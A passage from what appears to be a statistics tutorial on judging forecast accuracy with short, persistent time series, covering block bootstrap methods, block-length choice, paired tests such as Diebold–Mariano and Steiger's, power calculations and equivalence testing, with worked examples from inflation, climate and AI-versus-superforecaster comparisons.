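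One pair of series can't establish an error rate, and a less sensitive test would also have returned a high p-value. Armstrong and colleagues themselves call for more work on when the method helps. The block bootstrap failed because heavy smoothing leaves only a few slow swings in 100 points, and short blocks can't show how much those swings would vary from one sample to another. A team that scores 12-month moving averages of its forecasts runs the same risk and should score the unsmoothed months instead.

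### Drawing blocks of months

A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive months, so most neighbours stay together. Hans Künsch described the moving-block version in 1989:

1. List the months in order, keeping each forecast with its outcome. For R-squared, keep the model's squared error with the baseline's.
2. Choose a block length L and form every run of L consecutive months. The first run covers months 1 to L, the second covers months 2 to L + 1, and there are n − L + 1 runs in total.
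3. Draw runs at random with replacement and join them until there are at least n months. Cut off any excess.
4. Compute the score from the n joined months.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Drawing forecast blocks and outcome blocks separately simulates unrelated series with the same persistence. This works for testing whether the correlation is zero, but not for computing a confidence interval for it.

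The moving-block version samples the ends of the series less often than the middle. With 12 months and L = 3, January is in only one of the ten runs, while March is in three. If the year's only inflation spike came in December, 66% of the resamples would leave it out.

The circular bootstrap, which Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano proposed in 1992, treats the series as a circle, so in step 2 month 1 follows month n. There are then n possible runs, and every month has the same chance of being drawn. The share of resamples without the December spike falls to 32%. However, a few runs join the end of the series to its beginning, although those months were not adjacent in the original data.

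Politis and Romano's stationary bootstrap of 1994 also uses the circle, but it varies the block length at random:

1. Pick a starting month at random.
2. With probability 1 − 1/L, take the month that follows. With probability 1/L, jump to a new month picked at random.
3. Continue until there are n months, then compute the score and repeat as before.

In the stationary bootstrap, L is the average block length. The method is called stationary because the resampled series has the same statistical behaviour at every position, whereas fixed blocks put a break after every L months. It is less sensitive than fixed blocks to a poor choice of L, but with the best choice of L its estimate of the standard error is somewhat noisier.

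### Block length

Every join between blocks breaks the dependence between two neighbouring months, so short blocks give intervals that are too narrow. Long blocks preserve more dependence, but there are few of them, and two or three blocks are not enough to estimate how much blocks vary. The table shows both effects for the case above, 24 months with a = b = 0.7. The last two columns are calculated for a very long series cut into blocks of the given length, so they include only the effect of the joins.

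| Block length | Blocks per resample | Standard error as a share of the true one | Resulting coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 59% | 75% |
| 3 | 8 | 79% | 88% |
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 90% |
| 6 | 4 | 89% | 92% |
| 12 | 2 | 94% | 94% |

With only 24 months, coverage would be lower in every row and would drop most in the bottom row. A resample made of two 12-month blocks gives very little information about how one year differs from another.

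Politis and Halbert White published an automatic rule for this trade-off in 2004. It looks for the gap beyond which the autocorrelations are too small to distinguish from noise, estimates the strength of the dependence from those at shorter gaps, and returns the block length that should give the most accurate standard error. In 2009 they and Andrew Patton corrected an error in the version for the stationary bootstrap. The correction makes those blocks more than a quarter longer, so lengths from older software may be too short.

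For a correlation, the relevant series is the monthly product of the standardized forecast and outcome. If its autocorrelation is c = ab, the rule's ideal length for fixed blocks is

L = [6c²/(1 − c²)²]^(1/3) × n^(1/3)

With c = 0.49, the block length is 3.9 for 24 months of data and 3.1 for 12. It grows with the cube root of the amount of data, so eight times as much data only doubles it.

The rule must estimate c from the data, and with 24 months it ignores autocorrelations below about 0.48. The true autocorrelation in this example is 0.49, and short-sample estimates tend to be too low, so the rule will often miss the dependence and return too short a block. The rule is also designed to give an accurate standard error, which is not quite the same as good coverage. With only a few dozen months, it is sensible to choose the block length in advance, using the forecast horizon and a longer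 history of the outcome, and to report intervals for one shorter and one longer block as well.

Block resampling also makes intervals less accurate when the observations are independent. For the average of 12 independent, normally distributed monthly values, drawing four separate blocks of three months instead of single months lowers the percentile interval's coverage from about 91% to about 81%, because the interval is then based on only four block averages. Block resampling is therefore a poor default for data such as the 17 summers.

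### Twelve months in blocks of three

*Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used a moving-block bootstrap on a test period as short as the inflation team's. Its model links monthly counts of AI patent publications in the United States to Google searches about AI. Rafe and Das fitted the model to data up to 2022, scored it on the 12 months of 2023, and computed intervals from 1,000 resamples in three-month blocks.

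Twelve months contain ten such blocks, and each resample uses four of them. The order of the blocks doesn't affect an average error, so there are only 715 distinct resamples, compared with more than a million for single months. A thousand draws will produce about 490 of the 715, and further draws will mostly repeat those. A computer can instead calculate the exact bootstrap distribution from all 10,000 ordered choices of four blocks in less than a second.

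The paper's tables show the randomness that this would remove. Six versions of the model make identical patent forecasts because they differ only in how they predict searches. All six have a typical error of 471 patents, but each interval comes from its own random draws, so the lower limits range from 362 to 368 and the upper limits from 556 to 562. These differences are too small to matter when the intervals are about 195 patents wide.

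Rafe and Das state in their abstract that their model gives the best patent forecasts in the comparison, with an error of 471 against 532 for a model that uses only past patents. An appendix reports an interval of −61 to 167 for this difference of 61. The 2023 data are therefore compatible with either model being better. Resampling so few blocks tends to give intervals that are too narrow, so an interval with correct coverage would probably be wider.

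### Calibrating the interval

If an interval labelled 95% covers too little, one response is to find out what label would have been right. Olafsdottir and Mudelsee (2013), in *More accurate, calibrated bootstrap confidence intervals*, do this for the correlation between two climate series by bootstrapping the bootstrap. Their basic interval is r plus or minus a multiple of its block-bootstrap standard error, with the multiple taken from Student's t distribution. Calibration works as follows:

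1. Draw block resamples of the forecast–outcome pairs. In this artificial world the sample correlation r plays the part of the true correlation.
2. Draw a second set of block resamples from each first resample, and use them to compute intervals at several nominal levels, such as 95%, 97% and 99%.
3. For each level, find the share of the intervals that contain r.
4. Pick the level whose share is 95%, and compute the interval for the original data at that level.

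If intervals labelled 99% contain r in 95% of the first resamples, the team computes a 99% interval and reports it as a 95% one. With 2,000 first resamples and 1,000 second resamples drawn from each, this requires two million correlations, which is feasible for a series of a few dozen months.

Olafsdottir and Mudelsee report that calibration clearly improved coverage in simulations, bringing it within a few percentage points of the nominal level with as few as 20 observations. This is the most encouraging result for series of this length, and it is consistent with the double bootstrap's good performance on independent pairs.

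The simulated series, however, were first-order autoregressions without trends, and how much information 20 observations contain depends on their persistence. Calibration also can't correct for blocks that are too short. The first round of resampling breaks some of the dependence, so the second round measures the coverage shortfall in series that are less persistent than the original data. These results don't support relying on calibration with fewer than 20 months of data.

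### Measuring coverage on realistic data

A team can also measure coverage directly on simulated data that resemble its own. Pearce and colleagues did this for their odour forecasts before computing any results. They had 486 scored days, and the daily report counts were strongly dependent. They tested percentile, basic and BCa intervals from a moving-block bootstrap, each with blocks of 7, 14, 28, 56, 84 and 112 days, as well as a method called subsampling.

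Subsampling recomputes the score on every run of consecutive days of a chosen length in the real record and measures how far these scores fall from the full-record score. Scores from short runs vary more than a score from the full record, so the method scales the deviations down by the square root of the ratio of the lengths, with a correction for the overlap between each run and the full record. Because subsampling never joins blocks, it avoids artificial breaks, but it needs a record long enough to contain many informative runs.

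The main coverage test had four steps:

1. Fit a statistical process to the real data that reproduces the distribution of the values, the mixture of fast and slow persistence, and the link between each forecast and the forecast it competes with.
2. Generate one record of 200,000 days from the process and treat the score on it as the true value.
3. Generate 400 records of the real length and compute every candidate interval for each.
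4. Count how often each interval contains the true value.

A second check used resampled stretches of the real series instead of a fitted process. The researchers then chose the method with the highest coverage for each type of comparison. The chosen methods all had measured coverage below 95%, ranging from 63% for forecasts of which areas the reports would come from to 91% for the timing of forecasts. Chance in the simulation does not explain the shortfall, because with 400 records a method with true coverage of 95% would rarely have measured coverage below 93%.

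Bounds meant to hold for a whole group of comparisons did no better. The nominal 95% bounds held in 64% to 70% of the simulated records, and the nominal 99.9% bounds held in about 89%. The researchers therefore based their conclusion about forecasts three and four days ahead on the 99.9% bounds.

The choice of method changed one of the main conclusions. For forecasts one day ahead, the system's skill score was 0.145 higher than that of a forecast repeating the last recorded day. Bootstrap intervals for this gain excluded zero with either 7-day or 28-day blocks, but subsampling gave an interval of −0.038 to 0.214. The researchers had chosen subsampling for this comparison beforehand, so they couldn't switch to the bootstrap to make the gain look certain, and they call it unresolved in the abstract.

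Comparing the bootstrap interval with the Fisher interval is a quick way to check whether the bootstrap has failed. In another of their results, the monthly correlation between reports and gas was 0.92, the highest among 84 definitions of an odour episode. Resampling the 15 months gave a 99% interval of 0.82 to 0.99, while the Fisher formula for 15 independent months gives 0.69 to 0.98. Allowing for dependence should normally widen an interval, so the narrower bootstrap interval is a sign that there are too few months to resample. Pearce and colleagues recommend the wider interval as the more cautious of the two.

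The intervals' coverage was too low even with 486 days of data, which allowed long blocks and a detailed simulation. A team with 24 months of persistent data should therefore expect a 95% block interval to contain the true value less than 95% of the time. It can estimate the shortfall in an afternoon by running the same kind of simulation. The result will depend on the persistence assumed, so the team should try several values.

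### When an interval only describes the sample

In *Interpretable PM2.5 Forecasting for Urban Air Quality*, Gondal, Ul Qudous and colleagues (2026) forecast fine-particle pollution in Beijing for 23 successive weeks in the first half of 2025. They tested, among other things, whether adding a running average of a model's recent errors improves its forecasts. They resampled the weekly differences in error in blocks of three weeks, and caution that "the intervals are descriptive and do not establish population-level significance".

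The table gives the change in average weekly error for three forecasting models, in micrograms per cubic metre. Negative values mean that the correction helped.

| Model | Change | Interval, three-week blocks | Other block lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMAX | −0.49 | −3.91 to 2.25 | not reported |
| Prophet | −6.13 | −14.01 to −0.99 | excludes zero with two and four weeks |
| NeuralProphet | −9.25 | −18.98 to −0.25 | includes zero with four weeks |

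NeuralProphet has the largest improvement, but its conclusion is the least stable because the side of zero on which the confidence limit falls depends on whether the block length is three or four weeks. The 23 weeks of data are too few to determine which length is right, so the position of the limit is not a sound basis for a decision. Prophet's improvement doesn't depend on that choice, and the evidence for it is better.

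There are other reasons to treat the interval as descriptive. Each resample contains only about eight blocks, and no simulation has measured the coverage. Gondal and colleagues had also examined the test period while developing the models, so even a method with perfect coverage would not have its stated error rate. The weeks run from January to June, so they include no autumn and perhaps no change of regime. The interval of −14.01 to −0.99 shows how much Prophet's average improvement depends on which of these weeks are weighted more heavily, but it does not establish what the improvement would be the following winter.

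A paper that calls its intervals descriptive should not recommend a model because an interval excludes zero, since that uses the interval as a test. Nor should every time series get the descriptive label. If a team has at least five years of weakly dependent monthly data, a block length fixed in advance, and a simulation showing 90% coverage, it has a real confidence interval and should report it as a 90% one.

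For the inflation team's 12 months of data, a block bootstrap interval is descriptive. If inflation and the forecasts both have autocorrelations near 0.7, the interval for model A's correlation of 0.60 mainly shows how much that correlation depends on one part of the year. The team can describe it that way and report it alongside the effective sample size of 4 months and the range of −0.82 to 0.99.

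## Testing whether one model beats another

Models A and B may differ in quality even though their separate intervals overlap. A jump in energy prices hurts both scores and a quiet month helps both, so much of the luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Suppose each score has a standard error of s, and the sampling errors of the two scores have a correlation of c. The standard error of the difference is then

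s × √(2(1 − c))

If two scores each have standard error s, their 95% intervals stop overlapping once the scores are 3.92s apart. The difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 of its own standard errors. That threshold is 2.77s if the sampling errors of the two scores have a correlation c of 0, and only 1.24s if c is 0.8. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference, but the difference can be significant even when they overlap.

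*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments, on 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.096, with an interval of 0.076 to 0.116. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 (0.099 to 0.146). If the two sampling errors were independent, the difference of 0.026 would be about 1.7 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.10. Bootstrapping the difference itself gave a p-value below 0.001, which implies that c, the correlation between the two errors, was at least 0.7.

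The gain in precision also appears in comparisons among the models, all from 2024 or earlier. On the full set of 1,000 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.123, GPT-4 Turbo 0.126 and GPT-4o 0.128, each with an interval of about ±0.006. The paired p-values against Claude were 0.096 for GPT-4 Turbo and below 0.01 for GPT-4o. Many questions had forecasts for several dates, and half the questions combined two others from the same set, so a bootstrap should resample linked forecasts together.

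### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap changes one thing in the earlier procedure, which is that every draw includes both models:

1. Put each month's outcome, model A's forecast and model B's forecast in one row. Leave out months that only one model forecast.
2. Draw n rows with replacement. If the months are dependent, draw blocks of consecutive rows.
3. Compute both models' scores from the same drawn rows and record A's score minus B's.
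4. Repeat 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded differences are the ends of the 95% interval.

Subtracting the observed difference from each bootstrap difference centres them on zero. The two-sided p-value is the share of these centred differences that are at least as far from zero as the observed difference.

Drawing separate months for the two models would be a serious error because it ignores that some months are easier or harder for both, which makes the interval as wide as it would be for independent samples. Even with paired draws, the percentile interval is too narrow with 12 months, and a single month can decide which model leads. Recomputing the difference with each month left out in turn would show whether the lead depends on one month.

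### Squared errors and the Diebold–Mariano test

For out-of-sample R-squared, the comparison simplifies if both models have the same baseline:

R²_A − R²_B = (B's squared errors − A's squared errors) / baseline's squared errors

Suppose the squared errors over 12 months add up to 8 for A, 9 for B and 12 for the baseline. R-squared is then 0.33 for A and 0.25 for B, and the difference is (9 − 8)/12, or about 0.08. The denominator is the baseline's total squared error, which is always positive, so A has the higher R-squared in exactly those resamples where it has the smaller squared error. The team can therefore test the squared errors and ignore the baseline, as Hawinkel and colleagues advise.

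Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. For each month, compute B's squared error minus A's and call it dₜ. Let d̄ be the average of these differences, γ₀ their variance (dividing by n) and γₖ the covariance between differences k months apart. For forecasts h months ahead, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √{[γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ₍ₕ₋₁₎)] / n}

The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of good forecasts h months ahead are dependent only over that span. In large samples, |DM| exceeds 1.96 only 5% of the time if the models are equally accurate. In small samples it does so too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies DM by

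√{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n}

and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For one-month-ahead forecasts, the corrected test is exactly the ordinary paired t-test on the monthly differences. The table shows how large the uncorrected DM has to be for significance at the 5% level after the correction.

| Forecasts (n) | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
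|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.30 | 2.78 | 4.08 |
| 24 | 2.11 | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| 60 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.20 |

The correction can't fix a bad variance estimate. With 12 forecasts made six months ahead, the test relies on five covariances, the last of them computed from only seven pairs of months. The estimated variance can be negative, in which case the statistic is undefined.

Pairing also removes much of the dependence over time. Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, examined weather forecasts started every 12 hours by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The errors of consecutive five-day forecasts had an autocorrelation of 0.76, because hard-to-predict weather can last a week or more. The differences in error between two versions of the system had an autocorrelation of only 0.15. A team testing squared errors should therefore choose its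 block length from the differences, not from either model's errors.

Geer found that even this weak dependence made the ordinary t-test produce too many false positives, and that its error bars should be 22% longer. He recommends a fixed inflation factor taken from a long record, because an estimate from 360 forecasts could easily vary between 12% and 31%. An estimate from a few dozen months would be far worse.

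### When one model contains the other

Suppose model A is model B with the unemployment rate added. If unemployment is useless for predicting inflation, its true coefficient is zero and the two models are identical in the population. Their forecasts differ only because that coefficient is estimated with error. The differences dₜ shrink towards zero as the estimate improves, so the usual normal approximation for the Diebold–Mariano test can fail. The estimation error also makes A's squared errors larger on average, which biases the test against the larger model.

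Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a remedy in 2007, which gives back the penalty for estimation error:

gₜ = (B's error)² − [(A's error)² − (B's forecast − A's forecast)²]

The team then tests whether the average of gₜ is greater than zero, with a one-sided critical value of 1.645 in large samples.

Suppose the unpredictable part of inflation has a variance of 1, unemployment explains a further 0.05, and the error in estimating its effect adds 0.10 to A's mean squared error. The mean squared error is then 1.10 for A and 1.05 for B. The two forecasts differ by unemployment's effect plus the estimation error, so their squared difference averages 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and the average of gₜ is 1.05 − 1.10 + 0.15 = 0.10. Given enough data, the adjusted test will favour A even though A's forecasts are less accurate.

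Both results are correct, because the two tests have different purposes. The adjusted test checks whether unemployment contains any information about future inflation. An economist studying what drives inflation may want to know that, but a team choosing which forecast to publish needs the unadjusted comparison. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White showed in 2006 that a Diebold–Mariano-type test remains valid for this second purpose if each model is re-estimated on a moving window of fixed length. The test then compares the two forecasting methods, including their estimation error.

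Testing whether a regression with an intercept has a positive R-squared against the historical mean is also a nested comparison, because the historical mean is the same regression with all slopes set to zero. If the R-squared is negative but the Clark–West statistic is significant, the predictor may contain real information about the outcome, but it has not yet produced a useful forecast.

### Comparing two correlations

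The Diebold–Mariano test needs a separate score for each month, and a correlation doesn't provide one. Siegert and colleagues recommend two methods designed for correlations that share an outcome: a test that James Steiger described in 1980 and a confidence interval that Guang Yong Zou proposed in 2007.

For the central European summers (n = 17), the forecasts from average land-surface conditions had r_A = 0.56 (Fisher interval 0.11 to 0.82), and those from each year's actual conditions had r_B = 0.80 (0.52 to 0.92). The two sets of forecasts correlated with each other at r_AB = 0.62.

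Many climate studies have tested such differences as if the correlations came from independent samples. On Fisher's scale the two correlations are 0.63 and 1.10, and the test statistic is their difference times √((n − 3)/2), which equals 1.23. The one-sided p-value is 0.11.

Steiger's test takes the link between the forecasts into account. First compute

D = 1 − r_A² − r_B² − r_AB² + 2 × r_A × r_B × r_AB

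and then

T = (r_B − r_A) × √{(n − 1)(1 + r_AB) / [2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r_A + r_B)²(1 − r_AB)³]}

Here D is 0.218 and T is 1.69. On a t distribution with n − 3 = 14 degrees of freedom, the one-sided p-value is 0.057. This is stronger evidence than the p-value of 0.11 from the same 17 summers, but it is still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Zou's interval starts from the separate Fisher intervals, l_A to u_A and l_B to u_B, and an estimate of the correlation between the two sampling errors:

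c = [(r_AB − ½ × r_A × r_B)(1 − r_A² − r_B² − r_AB²) + r_AB³] / [(1 − r_A²)(1 − r_B²)]

The limits for the difference are

lower = (r_B − r_A) − √[(r_B − l_B)² + (u_A − r_A)² − 2c(r_B − l_B)(u_A − r_A)]

upper = (r_B − r_A) + √[(u_B − r_B)² + (r_A − l_A)² − 2c(u_B − r_B)(r_A − l_A)]

For central Europe, c is 0.42 and the interval is −0.05 to 0.65. If c were set to zero, the interval would be −0.14 to 0.71, so allowing for the link shortens it by about a sixth. The table also covers the three other regions.

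| Region | r_A | r_B | r_AB | p, link ignored | p, Steiger | Zou's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Europe | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.109 | 0.057 | −0.05 to 0.65 |
| Eastern Asia | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.097 | 0.053 | −0.07 to 0.89 |
| Northeastern Brazil | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.023 | < 0.001 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| Western Africa | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.371 | 0.026 | −0.09 to 0.29 |

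The improvement is almost the same in eastern Asia and northeastern Brazil, but the evidence for it is much stronger in Brazil. The two forecasts there are more alike and the better one is more accurate, so a gap of this size is less likely to arise by chance.

For Western Africa, Steiger's test gives p = 0.026, which is significant at the 5% level, but Zou's interval includes zero. Part of this conflict arises because the p-value is one-sided and the interval is two-sided. The matching two-sided p-value is about 0.05. But a 90% interval, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, would still include zero, running from about −0.05 to 0.23.

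Zou's formula gets the lower limit by subtracting a square root from the observed difference. The square root combines the distance from r_B down to l_B (0.33) with the distance from r_A up to u_A (0.19). These distances differ because Fisher intervals are lopsided in small samples. Even if c were exactly 1, the square root would be 0.33 − 0.19 = 0.14, which is more than the observed difference of 0.06, so the interval would include zero however similar the two forecasts were.

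Siegert and colleagues confirmed the problem by simulating 100,000 data sets of 20 years for each of several values of r_AB, with a true correlation of 0.4 for both forecasts. Steiger's test gave false positives 5% of the time at every value of r_AB. Zou's interval was accurate up to an r_AB of about 0.8 and too wide beyond that, though it improved with larger samples. The test that ignores the link between the forecasts gave far fewer than 5% false positives, which means it also misses real improvements.

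For western Africa, Steiger's test is therefore the better guide to whether there is an improvement, but it is sensitive to rounding when the forecasts are this similar. The published correlations, rounded to two decimals, give T = 1.81 and p = 0.046 instead of the reported 2.12 and 0.026, so r_AB needs at least three decimals. Even if the improvement of 0.06 is real, it may not matter to anyone using the forecasts.

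If a paper doesn't report r_AB, the formula can be used to calculate the r_AB needed for a significant difference. GenCast's correlation with the North Atlantic Oscillation was 0.37 over 21 winters, and SEAS5's was 0.25. For that difference to be significant in a one-sided test, the two systems' forecasts would have to correlate with each other at about 0.94. Siegert and colleagues note that two systems with low skill are typically not highly correlated, so the difference is very unlikely to be significant.

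The inflation team's correlations are 0.60 and 0.45. If the two models' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, Steiger's one-sided p-value is 0.20 and Zou's interval for the difference is −0.23 to 0.60. Both methods assume normal data and independent months, and persistence from one month to the next would normally add to the uncertainty.

Pincheira and Hardy offer a test of equal correlations that allows for dependence over time. It uses seven monthly quantities: the outcome, the two forecasts, the forecasts' squares and their products with the outcome. The test requires estimating 28 long-run variances and covariances. If the outcome and both forecasts average zero, a simpler version requires only 10. Twelve months are too few for either version, so the team's practical alternative is a paired block bootstrap, with the results treated as a description of the sample.

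Pincheira and Hardy compared two inflation forecasts for a group of OECD countries and rejected equal correlations more often than equal squared errors. The forecast with the higher correlation can also have the larger squared error, so the team should choose its score before running either test.

### How many forecasts a comparison needs

Siegert and colleagues estimated the power of Steiger's test by simulation, and the method works for any test:

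1. Choose the true values of r_A, r_B and r_AB, and the number of forecasts n.
2. Draw n sets of two forecasts and an outcome from a normal distribution with those correlations.
3. Run the test on the simulated data.
4. Record whether it finds a significant difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (they used 100,000 repetitions).
6. The share of significant results is the power. If r_A and r_B are equal, it is the rate of false positives.

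With the true correlations set to the values in the table of regions and 17 summers of data, a one-sided test at the 5% level had a power of 0.50 for central Europe, 0.51 for eastern Asia, 0.54 for western Africa and 0.98 for northeastern Brazil. The test that ignores the link had lower power in every region and never detected the improvement for western Africa. Ten summers would be enough to reach a power of 0.80, the usual target in medical research, for northeastern Brazil, but the other three regions would each need more than 40.

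These power figures assume that the true improvement equals the observed one. Under that assumption, a p-value close to 0.05 always gives a power of about one half, because a repeat of the experiment is about equally likely to land on either side of the threshold. The power for central Europe therefore adds no information beyond its p-value of 0.057. A power calculation does add information when it uses the smallest improvement that would matter to the user, chosen before seeing the scores.

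Winter forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation would need to cover about 120 winters to show an improvement in correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 with a power of 0.80. With 17 winters, a second system would need a correlation of about 0.7 to show an improvement over a first system with almost no skill. Reliable satellite observations don't go back 120 years, so the modern record is too short to detect the improvement from 0.1 to 0.4 with that power.

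A difference between two models is much easier to detect when their forecasts are similar. Siegert and colleagues compared two versions of a model's forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, over 17 summers. A finer grid raised the correlation with observations from 0.78 to 0.85. The two versions' forecasts had a correlation of 0.971 with each other. Steiger's test, which accounts for that correlation, gave a p-value of 0.019, compared with 0.287 when it was ignored.

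For the inflation team, a large-sample calculation gives the number of independent months a two-sided 5% test needs to detect a true difference between 0.60 and 0.45 with power 0.80.

| Correlation between the two models' forecasts | Months needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 225 |
| 0.8 | about 95 |
| 0.9 | about 45 |

The team has 12 months of data, but if its two models are quite different, it would need nearly two decades of independent data to confirm the difference it reported.

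Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asked the same question about squared errors. For each setting, he simulated a million pairs of forecast-error series with equal true accuracy. He then found how far apart the mean squared errors must be for the better model's lead to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table converts his results for normal errors without serial dependence into percentages.

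| Forecasts | Errors unrelated | Error correlation 0.5 | Error correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 64% | 41% |
| 20 | 54% | 49% | 29% |
| 40 | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| 80 | 31% | 28% | 15% |
| 160 | 22% | 20% | 11% |

Each entry is the reduction in mean squared error that the better model needs in the sample for the difference to be significant. This reduction is also that model's out-of-sample R-squared with the other model as the baseline. With 20 forecasts and strongly correlated errors, an R-squared of 0.25 would therefore not be significant. Serial dependence generally increases the required reduction. For 40 forecasts and an error correlation of 0.9, it rises from 21% to 45% if both error series also have an autocorrelation of 0.9.

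These thresholds apply to the observed reduction. If a model's true reduction equals the threshold, its observed reduction will reach it only about half the time, so a power of 0.80 requires more data than the table indicates. Ashley concludes that evaluation periods much shorter than 40 observations are unlikely to be adequate, and that detecting a 20% reduction typically takes more than 100.

He checked this against two comparisons by other researchers. Over 96 quarters of US stock prices, a simple time-series model had a mean squared error 16% below that of a no-change forecast, with a Diebold–Mariano p-value of 0.06. Its error was 8% below that of a constant-growth forecast, with a p-value of 0.22. Even the 16% difference was barely detectable with 24 years of data.

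The other comparison looked like an exception, but its result depended partly on a single quarter. Two models of American wheat consumption differed only in whether they used prices from Kansas City or Chicago. Over 16 quarters, the Kansas City model had a 19% smaller mean squared error, and a bootstrap test put the p-value between 0.003 and 0.03. Such precision was possible because the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.99. However, both models made an exceptionally large error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the advantage fell to 15% and the median p-value rose to 0.08. Ashley advises plotting the errors before running any test.

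Weather centres have far more forecasts, but they look for much smaller improvements. Geer had 1,885 pairs of forecasts covering two and a half years. One experiment removed one of seven temperature sensors of the same type, carried on different satellites. This raised the average error of five-day forecasts by about 0.5%, a typical size of change for one upgrade. A second experiment changed only the order in which the computer added up some numbers, so any difference in accuracy was due to chance.

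Geer then split the record into 31 blocks of 60 forecasts, or about a month each. In 9 blocks, removing the sensor made no difference or appeared to improve the forecasts. Only 2 blocks showed a significant loss of accuracy. The experiment with no scientific change also produced one significant result, and in one block it appeared to make forecasts about 2% worse. With 230 forecasts per block, Geer detected the sensor's effect in 3 of 8 blocks.

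His figures allow a rough estimate of how many forecasts would have been enough. Removing the sensor added 0.18 metres to the error in the forecast height of a pressure level, and the differences in error had a standard deviation of 1.77 metres. With his 22% allowance for dependence, the test would need about 1,100 forecasts to reach a power of 0.80, which takes a year and a half at two a day. An economist comparing monthly forecasts that were similarly close in accuracy would need about 90 years of data.

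### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

With so little power, most small comparisons will end without a significant difference. A large p-value doesn't show that the models are equally good, because it can also occur when the sample is too small to tell them apart.

To show equivalence, the team has to decide how large a difference it would be willing to ignore:

1. Before scoring the forecasts, choose a margin M, the smallest difference that would change the decision.
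2. Compute a 90% interval for the difference with a paired method.
3. If the whole interval lies between −M and M, the models are equivalent within that margin.

The procedure uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, so the matching confidence interval is 90%. If the interval extends below −M or above M, equivalence has not been established. If it also includes zero, the comparison has established neither a difference nor equivalence.

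Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting bots on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. In spring 2026 the bots scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with an interval of −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier they had scored −20.03. Metaculus warns that the spring 2026 result "should not be confused with a tie", because 99 questions are too few to establish a score of zero.

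*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the next round by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the summer intervals in the table.

| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bots' average score | −1.25 | −0.26 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.49 | 0.935 |
| 95% interval | −4.87 to 2.37 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |
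| 90% interval | −4.3 to 1.8 | about −5.5 to 5.0 |

Both tournaments are statistical ties in the sense that neither team's lead is significant. The summer lead is smaller and has a much larger p-value, but its interval is wider, so it rules out fewer possible differences. With a margin of 5 points, chosen here only for illustration, the results would show equivalence in the spring tournament but not in the summer one. Wilson also finds no significant change between the two rounds (p = 0.784), so the summer score isn't evidence that the bots improved after the spring.

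Another way to compare the teams is to count the questions each one won. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, though many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the professionals were more likely to win a given question, even though the average scores are too close to separate the teams.

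The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) relies partly on non-significant results. The one-sided p-values for the difference from superforecasters are 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors, so a 95% interval would include gaps of up to about three standard errors. Whether a gap that large counts as parity depends on the size of the standard error, which can't be determined from the p-value alone.

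The institute also acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that it uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer models. It plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Parity is plausible, since Cassi's system ranks above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions. However, an interval for each difference and a stated margin would be much better evidence than the four p-values.

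Showing that two models are equivalent usually takes more data than showing that they differ. Suppose the inflation team's models both have a true correlation of 0.5, their forecasts correlate at 0.8 with each other, and the team would ignore any difference below 0.1. The team would need about 250 independent months for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. With 12 months and an interval of −0.23 to 0.60, it can neither recommend A over B nor call them interchangeable. Siegert and colleagues see this lack of power as a reason to keep several forecasting systems running and combine their forecasts. The team could likewise average A and B until it has more data.

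## Judging the best of many models or specifications

Suppose the inflation team had built ten models instead of two, scored them all on the same 12 months and reported only the one with the highest correlation. Part of the winner's lead would usually be luck, so its score would be too high on average.

The bias is easy to work out when no candidate is better than another. Let all ten have a true correlation of 0.30 and independent sampling errors. On Fisher's scale, each observed correlation scatters around atanh(0.30) = 0.31 with a standard deviation of 1/√9, or one third. The highest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the best observed correlation is typically about

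tanh(0.31 + 1.54/3) = 0.68

The Fisher interval around 0.68 runs from 0.17 to 0.90, but it assumes the team chose the model before seeing any scores. When the model is chosen by its score, the interval misses the true value whenever the luckiest of the ten is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which happens 22% of the time. An ordinary bootstrap interval has the same fault, because it resamples the months for the winning model but doesn't repeat the selection.

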